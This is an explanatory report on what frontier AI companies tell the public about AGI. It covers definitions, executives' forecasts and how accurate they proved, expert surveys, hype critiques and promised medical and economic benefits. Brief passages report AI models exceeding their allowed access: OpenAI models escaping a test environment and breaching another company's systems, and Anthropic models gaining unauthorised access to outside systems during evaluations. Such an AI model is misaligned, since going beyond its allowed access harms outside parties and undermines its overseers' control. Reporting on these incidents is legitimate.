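# What frontier AI companies tell the public about AGI, and how the public responds

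## Who speaks, through which channels, and what "emphasising the positive" means

Frontier AI companies, or AI labs, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Much of what the public hears about AI's future comes from six of them: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. Several have announced they intend to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Their executives tell the public when AGI may arrive, what good it will do and what could go wrong, including human extinction.

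People, including those at the companies, disagree about whether the companies emphasise the positive. 虎嗅网's *奥特曼最新采访* (2026) summarises an August 2026 interview in which Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that the industry had failed at communication by dwelling on the risks and neglecting the gains. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about the word "emphasise", which people use in several senses. Whether any of the companies' statements change what the public believes is a separate question that needs a different kind of evidence.

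### What the companies mean by AGI

Most of the statements come from a handful of people: Altman and Greg Brockman, the president, at OpenAI; Dario Amodei at Anthropic; Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, at Google DeepMind; Mark Zuckerberg at Meta; Satya Nadella at Microsoft; and Elon Musk at xAI.

The term "artificial general intelligence" is older than OpenAI or DeepMind. Mark Gubrud, a physicist, used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. According to *AGI*, a briefing by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, he meant AI that rivals the human brain in complexity and speed and could serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. Hardly anyone noticed the term at the time. A few years later, Legg suggested it to some researchers who needed a book title, and it stuck, according to 虎嗅网's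 *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026).

Each company has since defined AGI in its own way. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system could meet this definition without thinking or feeling anything like a person. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed five levels, from "Emerging" AGI, which matches unskilled people at non-physical tasks, to "Superhuman" AGI, which outperforms every skilled person. They placed ChatGPT at the lowest level, so by their scale a weak form of AGI already existed in 2023, although OpenAI's definition had not been met.

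Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". In a 2024 essay he described it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies. Nadella has proposed a test of 10% annual world economic growth, which METR lists among the definitions based on effects instead of abilities. Musk has used AGI for AI that is smarter than the smartest human, a much higher bar than OpenAI's. Zuckerberg talks mostly about "personal superintelligence", which describes a product (an assistant that helps each user towards their own goals) more than a level of ability.

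Superintelligence usually means AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The early AGI researchers expected it to come after AGI, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. Musser explains that generality is separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Two executives who give the same date for AGI may therefore be making different predictions.

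For several years, OpenAI's definition of AGI also affected its contract with Microsoft, whose commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through the companies' own posts. The phrase "most economically valuable work" was too vague for a contract, and in December 2024 reporters revealed a firmer test, which required systems able to generate the maximum profit due to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. (The Decoder describes the profit test as an addition to the older wording, so a system would have had to meet both conditions.) In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology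 progress", which Willison reasonably takes as the end of the clause.

After that, OpenAI could use the word without contractual consequences, and it soon did. At a press briefing on 3 September 2026 for the launch of GPT-6 Astra, Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra qualified and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). When a journalist asked whether this was a formal declaration, he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, then said without qualification that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Not long before, Altman himself had called AGI an extremely vague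 term, according to 吴 (2026, *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*).

### Channels and audiences

What executives say depends on their audience and on the legal requirements of the format. Chief executives' essays are the least constrained. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000) both appeared on the men's personal websites in autumn 2024 and were written for general readers. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (Barkett, 2026) treats such essays as a genre with its own conventions, and so does not compare them with shareholder letters, testimony or technical posts. The same caution applies to measuring a company's optimism across all its communications.

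Company blogs and charters have a more mixed readership of customers, policymakers and engineers deciding where to work. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* called for a global conversation about how to govern AI systems and share their benefits, and pointed to the cap on its shareholders' returns. That passage could reassure both regulators and potential recruits.

The choice of host matters a good deal in interviews. In October 2026 Altman talked over a beer with John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Their conversation, in Cheeky Pint's *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (2026), ranged from software vulnerabilities and the containment of superhuman models to revenue per gigawatt, topics for people who run or fund technology businesses. Press briefings serve several audiences at once. At the one where Brockman welcomed the AGI era, OpenAI's chief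 scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told the same reporters that the company would need to strengthen its ability to monitor such models.

Testimony goes to legislators, who choose the questions and can punish a false answer. Advertisers speak mainly to customers, have perhaps thirty seconds of paid time, and have no general duty to mention that the product's makers worry about human extinction.

Securities filings are for investors. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company must submit in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. The law requires every such company to set out its risks, as Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, and one that leaves out something important may be sued. A warning in an S-1 is therefore weaker evidence of candour than the same warning in an advertisement. Anthropic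 also tells investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", a line that Chakravorti (2026) highlights in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. That concern gives the company a reason to warn the public less.

Investors read the essays as well as the filings. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that large, vague promises work well on investors. While nobody has settled how a technology will make money, many different ones can see their own hopes in it.

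### From a statement to an attitude

Suppose an executive promises that AI will cure most diseases. For that promise to change a voter's view of AI regulation, a journalist usually has to pick it out of everything else the company released that week. The voter has to come across the story. She has to believe it, or at least shift a little, and the new belief has to bear on what she wants the government to do. The chain can break at any link. (It also has a bypass, since people see advertisements, read executives' posts and use the products themselves.)

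Journalists can give readers a very different impression of a filing than the company does, as the coverage of Anthropic's S-1 shows. In its own notice of the filing, Anthropic (2026) gave the stock exchange, the ticker symbol and the names of two banks. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (2026) both led with the danger.

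Each link calls for its own kind of study:

| Part of the chain | What can test it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The statement itself | Content analysis: researchers sort a defined body of texts into categories by explicit rules and count the results. Critical discourse analysis: they read closely for how wording and structure support a speaker's authority | Whether anyone heard the statement or believed it |
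| Statement to news | Comparison of company texts with the coverage they receive | Whether people saw the coverage |
| News to exposure | Records of what people read and watch; surveys of what they remember | What people made of it |
| Exposure to belief | Survey experiments: researchers give randomly chosen groups different messages and compare their answers | Whether the effect lasts, and whether these people would have met the message in ordinary life |
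| Belief to policy attitude | Repeated interviews with the same people; experiments that measure both | Whether the belief moved the attitude, the attitude moved the belief, or something else moved both |

Barkett acknowledges that critical discourse analysis, the method he or she uses, can identify what a text does rhetorically but cannot establish how readers interpret it. Survey experiments can show that a message affects people who have just read it, but they don't measure how often companies send that message.

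It is hard to test the whole chain by polling the public before and after a big announcement, because other news can affect the results. In the same week as Brockman's briefing, Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their models. Worry about the pace of AI had also been growing since July, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and breached another company's systems, as Fried recounts. Any of these could have changed the results of a September poll.

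Experimenters can vary what a message stresses, or who delivers it. Stressing some considerations over others, so that the audience gives them more weight, is called emphasis framing. Suppose a town is deciding whether to let an AI system dispatch its ambulances. Two leaflets both accurately say that crews would arrive two minutes sooner on average and that a failure could leave the town without dispatch for an hour. One opens with the faster arrival and returns to it twice, and the other does the same with the failure. If researchers hand out the leaflets at random and readers of the first support the system more, the difference is the effect of emphasis framing.

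If two groups read the same leaflet, one signed by the company that sells the system and the other by the town's ambulance crews, a difference in how they respond is a messenger effect, meaning it is due to who delivers the message. The effect may not always favour the crews. Readers may discount the company's promises but still take its warnings seriously, since it stands to lose by giving them.

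### Four meanings of emphasis

The claim that a company "emphasises the positive" can mean that it gives more space to benefits than to risks. This is the easiest version to test, because people who count words or sentences by the same rules should get about the same answer. But counting is crude, since one short sentence about extinction may outweigh a page about productivity.

The claim may instead be about detail, meaning that the writer names a specific disease and decade when describing benefits but describes the risks only as "serious challenges". A researcher can score this too, though what counts as specific is more open to argument. Or the claim may be about placement, with the benefits at the beginning or end and the risks in the middle, where a skimming reader misses them.

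Critics usually care most about whether a company promises more benefit than the evidence warrants. This is harder to test than space, detail and placement, which readers can check in the text itself. It requires an independent estimate of how large the benefits and risks are, and people who disagree about AGI disagree about that estimate. If the benefits will in fact far exceed the risks, a text that gave both equal room would be slanted. Belsunces Gonçalves describes hype as amplifying positive implications and playing down limitations, and argues that promises about AGI reach so far ahead that checking them in the present is difficult or impossible. This is a problem for critics too, because if nobody can verify a promise, nobody can show that it is too large, only that the speaker was more certain than was justified.

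OpenAI's Charter emphasises the positive in what it puts first, but it describes a danger in more detail than any benefit. The mission of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity" appears near the top, and the first principle is about spreading the benefits widely, yet the Charter names no particular benefit, such as a disease cured or a new invention. Its most specific passage is about a late race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". There OpenAI commits to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival succeeds within two years.

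Anthropic's S-1 is harder to classify. By Chakravorti's figures, risk factors take up 69,800 of its about 240,000 words, or 29%. That is more than four times the length of Meta's risk section in Mills's comparison, although the quantum-computing company Quantinuum also wrote a long one, at 50,400 words. The risks are also specific. For example, Anthropic discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The length and detail of these disclosures make it hard to call the document rosy, but their placement is more favourable to the company. The cover gives Anthropic's purpose as developing advanced AI for "the long-term benefit of humanity", while the risk factors begin on page 26, although the cover does direct readers to them.

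Readers disagree about whether Anthropic's S-1 filing is candid enough about AI's risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complains that the company mentions existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects) only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down the danger "quite a lot". Chakravorti, who keeps a public register of AI harms and would like companies to use something similar in their reporting, objects that Anthropic covers the risks to its shareholders but omits the harm its products could do to everyone else. By his reading, the filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the erosion of workers' skills. Mills, however, called the filing "unusually candid".

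## Forecasts of when AGI will arrive, and how much uncertainty they admit

In 2011, a year after he co-founded DeepMind, Shane Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Belsunces Gonçalves lists this forecast beside later ones by the industry's leaders. It is still among the easiest to check because Legg named both a year and a probability, while most of the later forecasts lack one or the other.

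### The dates

Altman's forecasts have differed in what they predict as well as when. In *The Intelligence Age*, in September 2024, he wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days" and that it might take longer. Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and four thousand is September 2035. A few months later, he told Bloomberg that AGI would "probably get developed" before Donald Trump's presidential term ends in January 2029, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*.

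Since then he has talked more about a "singularity", the point at which AI advances too fast for people to follow or control. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". In July 2026 he said the singularity had come, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). By December he was saying that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity", in a podcast interview quoted in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026). Read literally, this contradicts his July statement. Sanders points out that the singularity has no agreed threshold, so there is no way to show which statement was right. In the same interview Altman predicted nanobots and a space elevator, but said it was "hard to have a strong intuition" about how quickly models much smarter than people would deliver such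 things.

Amodei has been more consistent about what he is forecasting. In October 2024 he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, or much later. In January 2025 he told the World Economic Forum in Davos that "by 2026 or 2027" there would be AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Soon afterwards, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he said he expected models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields, able to do anything a person can do on a computer, in two, three or "maybe four" years. He put his confidence at "maybe 70 or 80 percent", and acknowledged that progress might stop and people might spend the next ten years laughing at him. Semafor reported that he argued in a January 2026 essay that powerful AI could be two years away.

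Belsunces Gonçalves also quotes Demis Hassabis as saying in June 2025 that AGI "will begin to happen in 2030". Hassabis told Steven Levy of *Wired* this after describing cured diseases and travel to the stars, so he may have meant that the benefits of AGI, rather than AGI itself, would begin in 2030. The boldest forecast came from Elon Musk, in late 2024. Gizmodo reported that he expected AI to be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, and that he was "100%" sure it would exceed the combined intelligence of all people by 2030. Musk's post called the first prediction "increasingly likely", but Gizmodo left out that hedge.

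| Who and when | What would arrive | Date | Stated confidence | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | AGI | By 2028 | 50% | Open |
| Altman, September 2024 | Superintelligence | "A few thousand days", about 2030 to 2035 | "Possible"; may take longer | Open |
| Altman, early 2025 | AGI | Before January 2029 | "Probably" | Open; OpenAI's president believes AGI is here |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest | Could be much later | No deadline to miss |
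| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all people at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | None | A year left at the outside |
| Amodei, early 2025 | AI of Nobel level that can do any remote job | Early 2027 to early 2029 | 70–80% | Open |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Powerful AI | Possibly early 2028 | "Could" | Open |
| Hassabis, June 2025 | AGI, or its benefits | Beginning in 2030 | None | Open |
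| Musk, late 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2025 | "Increasingly likely" | Missed on most definitions |
| Musk, late 2024 | AI smarter than all people combined | By 2030 | About 100% | Open |

Amodei's forecast has slipped slightly. At Davos, the latest date in his range was December 2027. A year later, he said powerful AI "could be" two years away, which would mean early 2028. That is a weaker claim than the "we will have" he used at Davos, so he may have changed his mind about the date, or only about how firmly to state it.

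### Reading "by 2026 or 2027"

In January 2025, a reader could have drawn several different probabilities from Amodei's Davos forecast for whether the systems he described would exist by 31 December 2026. He might have meant 2026 as the earliest plausible date, which could be taken as a 10% chance. He might instead have been giving his median, the date by which he thought arrival as likely as not, or a date by which he was nearly certain, say 95%, that they would arrive. On the last two readings, the deadline could be the end of 2026 or the end of 2027.

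Converting a probability of arrival by the end of 2027 into one for the end of 2026 requires an assumption. A simple one is that the systems could not arrive before January 2026, and that each month from then on they had the same chance of arriving if they had not arrived already. If *p* is the probability of arrival by the end of 2027, the probability by the end of 2026 is then 1 − √(1 − *p*).

| What "by 2026 or 2027" might mean | Chance of arrival by 31 December 2026 |
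|---|---|
| 2026 is the earliest plausible date (10% by the end of that year) | 10% |
| The median is the end of 2027 | 29% |
| The median is the end of 2026 | 50% |
| Arrival is nearly certain by the end of 2027 | 78% |
| Arrival is nearly certain by the end of 2026 | 95% |

The 29% and 78% figures assume that the monthly chance stays constant. If it rose over time, as it would if progress sped up, both figures would be lower.

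Amodei's other statements narrow the range. Three months before Davos, he had used 2026 as an early bound, which is evidence against the bottom row. If he put 75% on arrival by early 2029, as his remarks at the Council on Foreign Relations suggest, the same method gives about 35% for the end of 2026. Someone who took the Davos sentence to mean that arrival by then was nearly certain would have been almost three times as confident as Amodei seems to have been.

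If the systems have not arrived by the end of 2026, how much that should count against him also depends on how his forecast is read. If he meant that 2026 was only the earliest plausible date, there was a 90% chance that they would not have arrived by then. If he meant that he was nearly certain of 2027, the chance was 22%. Their absence would therefore be about four times as likely under the first reading, and it would count against him only if he meant the second.

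### Forecasts that have come due

Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". Fried reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September, helped improve a mathematical result on gaps between prime numbers. The forecast came true, because "novel insights" is an easy standard to meet and a new result in mathematics meets it. If the forecast meant insights that a system reaches by itself, judging it would also require knowing how much of the work Astra did. In the same passage, Altman said that 2027 might bring robots that can do tasks in the real world, but that date has not yet arrived.

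Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within twelve. Those deadlines fell in the autumn of 2025 and the spring of 2026. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so if he meant firms like his own, he was right about the direction and roughly right about the pace, but the forecast was much too early for all the world's software. He added that programmers would still have to specify what to build and judge whether a design was secure.

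Musk's first deadline passed at the end of 2025. By then AI was already close to the best people on some tests. Gizmodo notes that a Google system had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad that July. But an AI "more intelligent than any single human" would ordinarily be expected to handle a full day's work, not only a contest. METR rates software tasks by how long a human expert needs to complete them, then estimates the longest tasks a model can complete at a set success rate. In April 2026 the longest tasks that any model could complete 80% of the time were those that take an expert about an hour and a half, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Plenty of programmers could complete longer tasks at least as reliably, so Musk was wrong if his phrase is given its ordinary meaning.

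Greg Brockman told reporters at the GPT-6 Astra launch, "I think we're there", but the journalists who covered it defined AGI differently. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that OpenAI uses the term to mean systems generally smarter than humans. Franzen (2026) used the OpenAI Charter's wording in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, which refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

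Whether Astra meets the Charter's definition depends on whether "work" includes physical work. OpenAI designed Astra to navigate software much as a person does, moving between browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications. It does not do nursing, building or cooking, which are also economically valuable. If "work" means work done at a computer, Brockman has a case, though the launch did not settle it. Fried describes demonstrations in which Astra formatted a contract, built a 3D game and booked a tennis court. These show a range of abilities, but they do not compare Astra with people across most kinds of work. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported that Australian specialists disputed the claim.

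Siegler reports that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun, a claim no test could disprove. Siegler, who thinks the companies now use AGI as a marketing term, noted that Brockman and Altman were both already describing the launch as a moment people would look back on. If Brockman is right, Legg's even odds on 2028 were too cautious, and what Altman said would "probably" happen did happen, more than two years before his deadline.

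Amodei's Davos forecast covers "almost all things" and runs to the end of 2027. That plainly includes physical tasks, and AI is nowhere near fulfilling the forecast for those. For work done on a computer, which he described at the Council on Foreign Relations, the forecast looks far more plausible than it did when he made it, because AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

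### What outside forecasters expected

The study behind Gizmodo's headline is *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute puts new questions to the panel, known as LEAP. It includes more than 300 experts, such as computer scientists, economists and people in the AI industry, along with about 60 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events, and 1,400 members of the public. Murphy and colleagues concluded that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of what AI companies' leaders were saying about imminent superintelligence.

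For LEAP, the institute described three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer by itself. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform anything. The institute asked each expert what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average answers were 23% for rapid and 28% for slow. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) gives the question's wording correctly, but Gizmodo wrongly reported that the experts gave the tech leaders' timeline "only a 23% chance of actually happening".

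An expected share of votes is different from a probability. Two panellists could both answer 23% and mean different things. One is sure that 23% of her colleagues will pick the rapid scenario, so she gives it no chance of winning a majority. The other thinks there is a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone picks it, and a 77% chance that nobody will. The institute's own announcement also gave the figures as the chances of each scenario. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that it had left out the qualification that a scenario need only be the best match for reality, and wrote that the institute had promised to correct this in a later version of the report. The scenarios also ran to the end of 2030, three years past the end of Amodei's Davos range, so even a true probability of 23% would not have been the experts' estimate for his date.

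The institute asked panellists directly about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote to the institute's summary gives a different threshold, top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. Panellists estimated the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed, and the year they expected this to happen if it did.

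The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will arrive this century and, if it does, a 50% chance that it will arrive by 2050. Together, these imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. On the same condition, the experts gave a 25% chance of arrival by 2039, which implies about a 20% chance overall. Superforecasters gave 2047 as their median year, compared with the experts' 2050.

Amodei had given a 70–80% chance of something similar by early 2029. Different definitions explain part of the gap, since he set no limit on cost and did not require a panel to agree, but they can hardly explain all of it. He and the typical expert also disagreed about what would happen in the next few years.

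On narrower questions, though, outside forecasters have tended to predict progress later than it came. In 2022, according to Gizmodo, experts expected AI to win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, but it happened in 2025.

LEAP's panellists also forecast how long a task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The experts expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the superforecasters by 2028. AI agents were "often finishing" a day's work by December 2026, so the experts' forecast of 2030 already looks late, although that is a looser standard than an 80% success rate.

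The panel has been moving towards the companies' view. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They used a ten-point scale on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Both rounds came before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

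Some surveys of specialists don't ask for dates. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, most of whom had published at a leading conference, and got 111 replies. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of the respondents, 42% agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about", and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. AI safety researchers disagreed strongly with the first statement, while academics were close to neutral on average. Only about one in ten people replied, so the percentages may not represent specialists as a whole. The view that AGI is too distant to matter is also much harder to hold now than when he asked.

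Field cites an older survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the median expert expected AI to exceed human performance in 2061, and another with a median of 2060. He warns that results from even a few years ago may no longer hold, because ChatGPT changed what researchers expected.

### Funding, competition and inside knowledge

Belsunces Gonçalves attributes the companies' near, vague dates, which are likely to change, to what he calls deep hype. Ordinary hype about a product fades when the product disappoints, but deep hype attaches to promises so large and distant that no single disappointment can end it. Nobody has settled what AGI is, what people will use it for, when it will come or how it will make money, and each open question leaves room for another promise.

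Belsunces Gonçalves argues that forecast dates for AGI often move with fundraising rounds, pressure from rivals and a company's wish to stay ahead of them. In his account, the claim that AGI is close gives investors a reason to hurry and governments a reason to stay out of the way, while uncertainty about the date means nobody has to answer for missing it. Executives who present AGI as both imminent and out of reach can therefore keep raising money for it. Microsoft announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, and in April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion at a valuation of $300 billion, with AGI research as the stated purpose.

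Hanna and Bender (2025) likewise argue in *The Myth of AGI* that AGI is a vague label that lets technology executives collect billions in private capital and public spending without answering for results. They open with a forecast from Masayoshi Son, whose firm SoftBank led OpenAI's 2025 funding round. Son said AGI was coming "very, very soon" as he stood with President Trump at the launch of Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build AI infrastructure.

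Belsunces Gonçalves's list of dates is weak evidence of a financial motive. It includes Altman's date for superintelligence, Amodei's for powerful AI and Hassabis's for AGI. Different people forecasting different things would give different dates even if nobody were raising money. To show that funding drives the dates, he would need to follow one speaker over several years and find that the forecasts shortened before funding rounds, or that the speaker gave investors one date and colleagues another. His paper is theoretical and does not attempt this. The slippage in Amodei's dates fits the theory, but it fits honest, slightly overoptimistic forecasting equally well.

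Defenders of the executives can reply that insiders know more because they work with models months before anyone else does. OpenAI, for instance, concluded that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown security flaws on its own, and slowed the release to add safety tests before the public had used the model. Insiders have also watched the trend for longer. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei cited a prediction he and his colleagues made in 2019, when models could barely produce a coherent paragraph. They predicted that within five years such models would earn billions of dollars and help people write code. They were right, and he was extending the same trend by a few more years.

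People who have tried an unreleased model have a real advantage in predicting the next year, and the successful forecasts about code and novel insights support this. The advantage shrinks for longer forecasts, because nobody at OpenAI has seen a model from 2030. A forecast that far out depends on whether the trend continues, which outsiders can study too. People who expect AGI soon are also more likely to join a company trying to build it, and many of these employees own shares in it, so they might sincerely share a mistaken view.

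A forecast can benefit the company that makes it and still be correct. OpenAI stood to gain when Altman wrote that AI would soon produce novel insights, and AI then helped to produce them. Deep hype is a more persuasive explanation for his use of words like "singularity", which he could place in the past in July and in the future in December without contradicting any observable fact.

In that December interview, Altman also said he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself without human help, would go well for people. *Sam Altman says the singularity is near* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he wants AI companies to agree on common limits to the speed of self-improvement. That is hard to reconcile with the theory that presenting AGI as imminent gives governments a reason to keep out. Belsunces Gonçalves can answer that executives' warnings to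 legislators are another way of shaping the rules in their own favour. But if he reads calls for limits and calls for freedom as the same strategy, he has to explain what an executive without that strategy would do differently.

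## The promised benefits and how they are presented

In autumn 2024 Altman and Amodei each published an essay predicting enormous benefits if AI became as capable as they expected. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* forecasts "massive prosperity" and names a few spectacular achievements, with little explanation of how they would come about. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* goes field by field, proposes a mechanism for each benefit, and predicts nearly all of them five to ten years after powerful AI arrives. If it arrived in 2026, the earliest date Amodei thought plausible, that would mean 2031 to 2036.

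### The promises, field by field

The table covers both essays and Altman's 2025 follow-up, *The Gentle Singularity*.

| Field and author | Promise | Date | How AI would do it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (Amodei) | Prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease; perhaps 95% less cancer; lifespans of about 150 years | 5–10 years after powerful AI | AI does the whole job of a biologist, so major discoveries come ten times as fast | Experiments still take time; anti-ageing research needs reliable markers of ageing |
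| Mental health (Amodei) | Cures for most mental illness | Same | New drugs, finer measurement of neurons, AI coaching | Conditions rooted in brain structure may be harder |
| Growth in poorer countries (Amodei) | 20% a year | Same | Half from better economic decisions, half from the spread of new technology | A "dream scenario" that needs willing governments |
| Democracy (Amodei) | A lasting lead for democracies over autocracies | Same, loosely | Democracies secure the chips, gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that join them | "Not guaranteed, perhaps not even likely" |
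| Science (Altman, 2024) | A repaired climate, a space colony, all of physics | "Eventually" | Deep learning keeps improving with scale | Computing power and energy |
| Living standards (Altman, 2024) | Everyone's life could be better than anyone's is now | None | The same | Cheap, plentiful computing |
| Science (Altman, 2025) | A decade of research in a year, or a month | None | AI speeds up research on AI | Offered only as an "if" |
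| Living standards (Altman, 2025) | "Wildly abundant" intelligence and energy | 2030s | Robots build robots; automated data centres cut the cost of intelligence almost to that of electricity | Good governance, safe AI, wide access |

Amodei usually says how large the benefits will be and when they will arrive, while Altman usually doesn't. Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) called Altman's answers "long on enthusiasm but short on specifics". The criticism is fair, although a thousand-word essay has little room to explain how the benefits would come about. Altman's prediction that AI will "eventually" fix the climate can't be proved wrong, because it has no deadline.

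Altman's clearest condition is infrastructure. He warned that without enough chips and energy, people would fight wars over AI and it would become mostly a tool for the rich. OpenAI also needed money to build infrastructure, and Axios pointed out that it was then closing a funding round of about $6 billion. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, called the essay a sales pitch, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). The Algorithmic Bridge's *tech money and people* doubts this, because OpenAI already had more willing investors than it could use and was reportedly asking each for at least $250 million. That is a good answer for that round, but OpenAI raised far more the following spring, so Altman still had future investors to impress.

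OpenAI has since given the word "abundance" a more modest meaning. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that with abundant intelligence and energy, and good governance, "we can theoretically have anything else". Friar, in *building abundant intelligence*, defines abundance for the company as intelligence that keeps getting more capable, more affordable and more valuable to its users. She proposes to measure progress by how much useful work this intelligence makes possible, how efficiently OpenAI delivers it and how widely people share the benefits, a standard OpenAI could meet without curing any disease.

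Hassabis, at Google DeepMind, offers a similar vision of cured diseases and travel to the stars, but he can point to a scientific tool that already exists. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Amodei cites AlphaFold as a proof of principle for his medical forecast, though he notes that both the tool and the problem it solves are narrow.

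### How far Amodei's numbers hold up

Amodei warns that his list of medical advances is not based on any rigorous method, but he does argue for it. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new technique for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of all progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could also have been made sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that clever enough researchers could make hundreds more such discoveries, and that millions of AI researchers working in parallel could make them at least ten times as fast, achieving 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten.

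The tenfold figure depends on how many important discoveries people are overlooking now. The CRISPR example shows only that they overlooked one for a long time.

Amodei notes that the cancer death rate has been falling by about 2% a year, which he says puts people on track to eliminate most cancer this century even without AI. At that pace, the rate would be 64% lower after 50 years and 87% lower after 100, so "most" is right. But the 95% reduction he calls possible would take about 148 years, well beyond the century of progress he is counting on, so AI would have to speed up the existing trend more than tenfold.

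His growth figures also depend on the most favourable end of his range. He puts income per head in sub-Saharan Africa at about $2,000. Growth of 20% a year would raise that to $5,000 in five years and $12,400 in ten. China's income per head is now about $13,000, so sub-Saharan Africa would reach that level in roughly ten years, not five, and population growth would delay it further. He adds that much of the rest of the developing world would pass the current American level, which he puts at $75,000. Only countries that already have about $12,000 per head could do so in ten years at that rate, and most developing countries are poorer.

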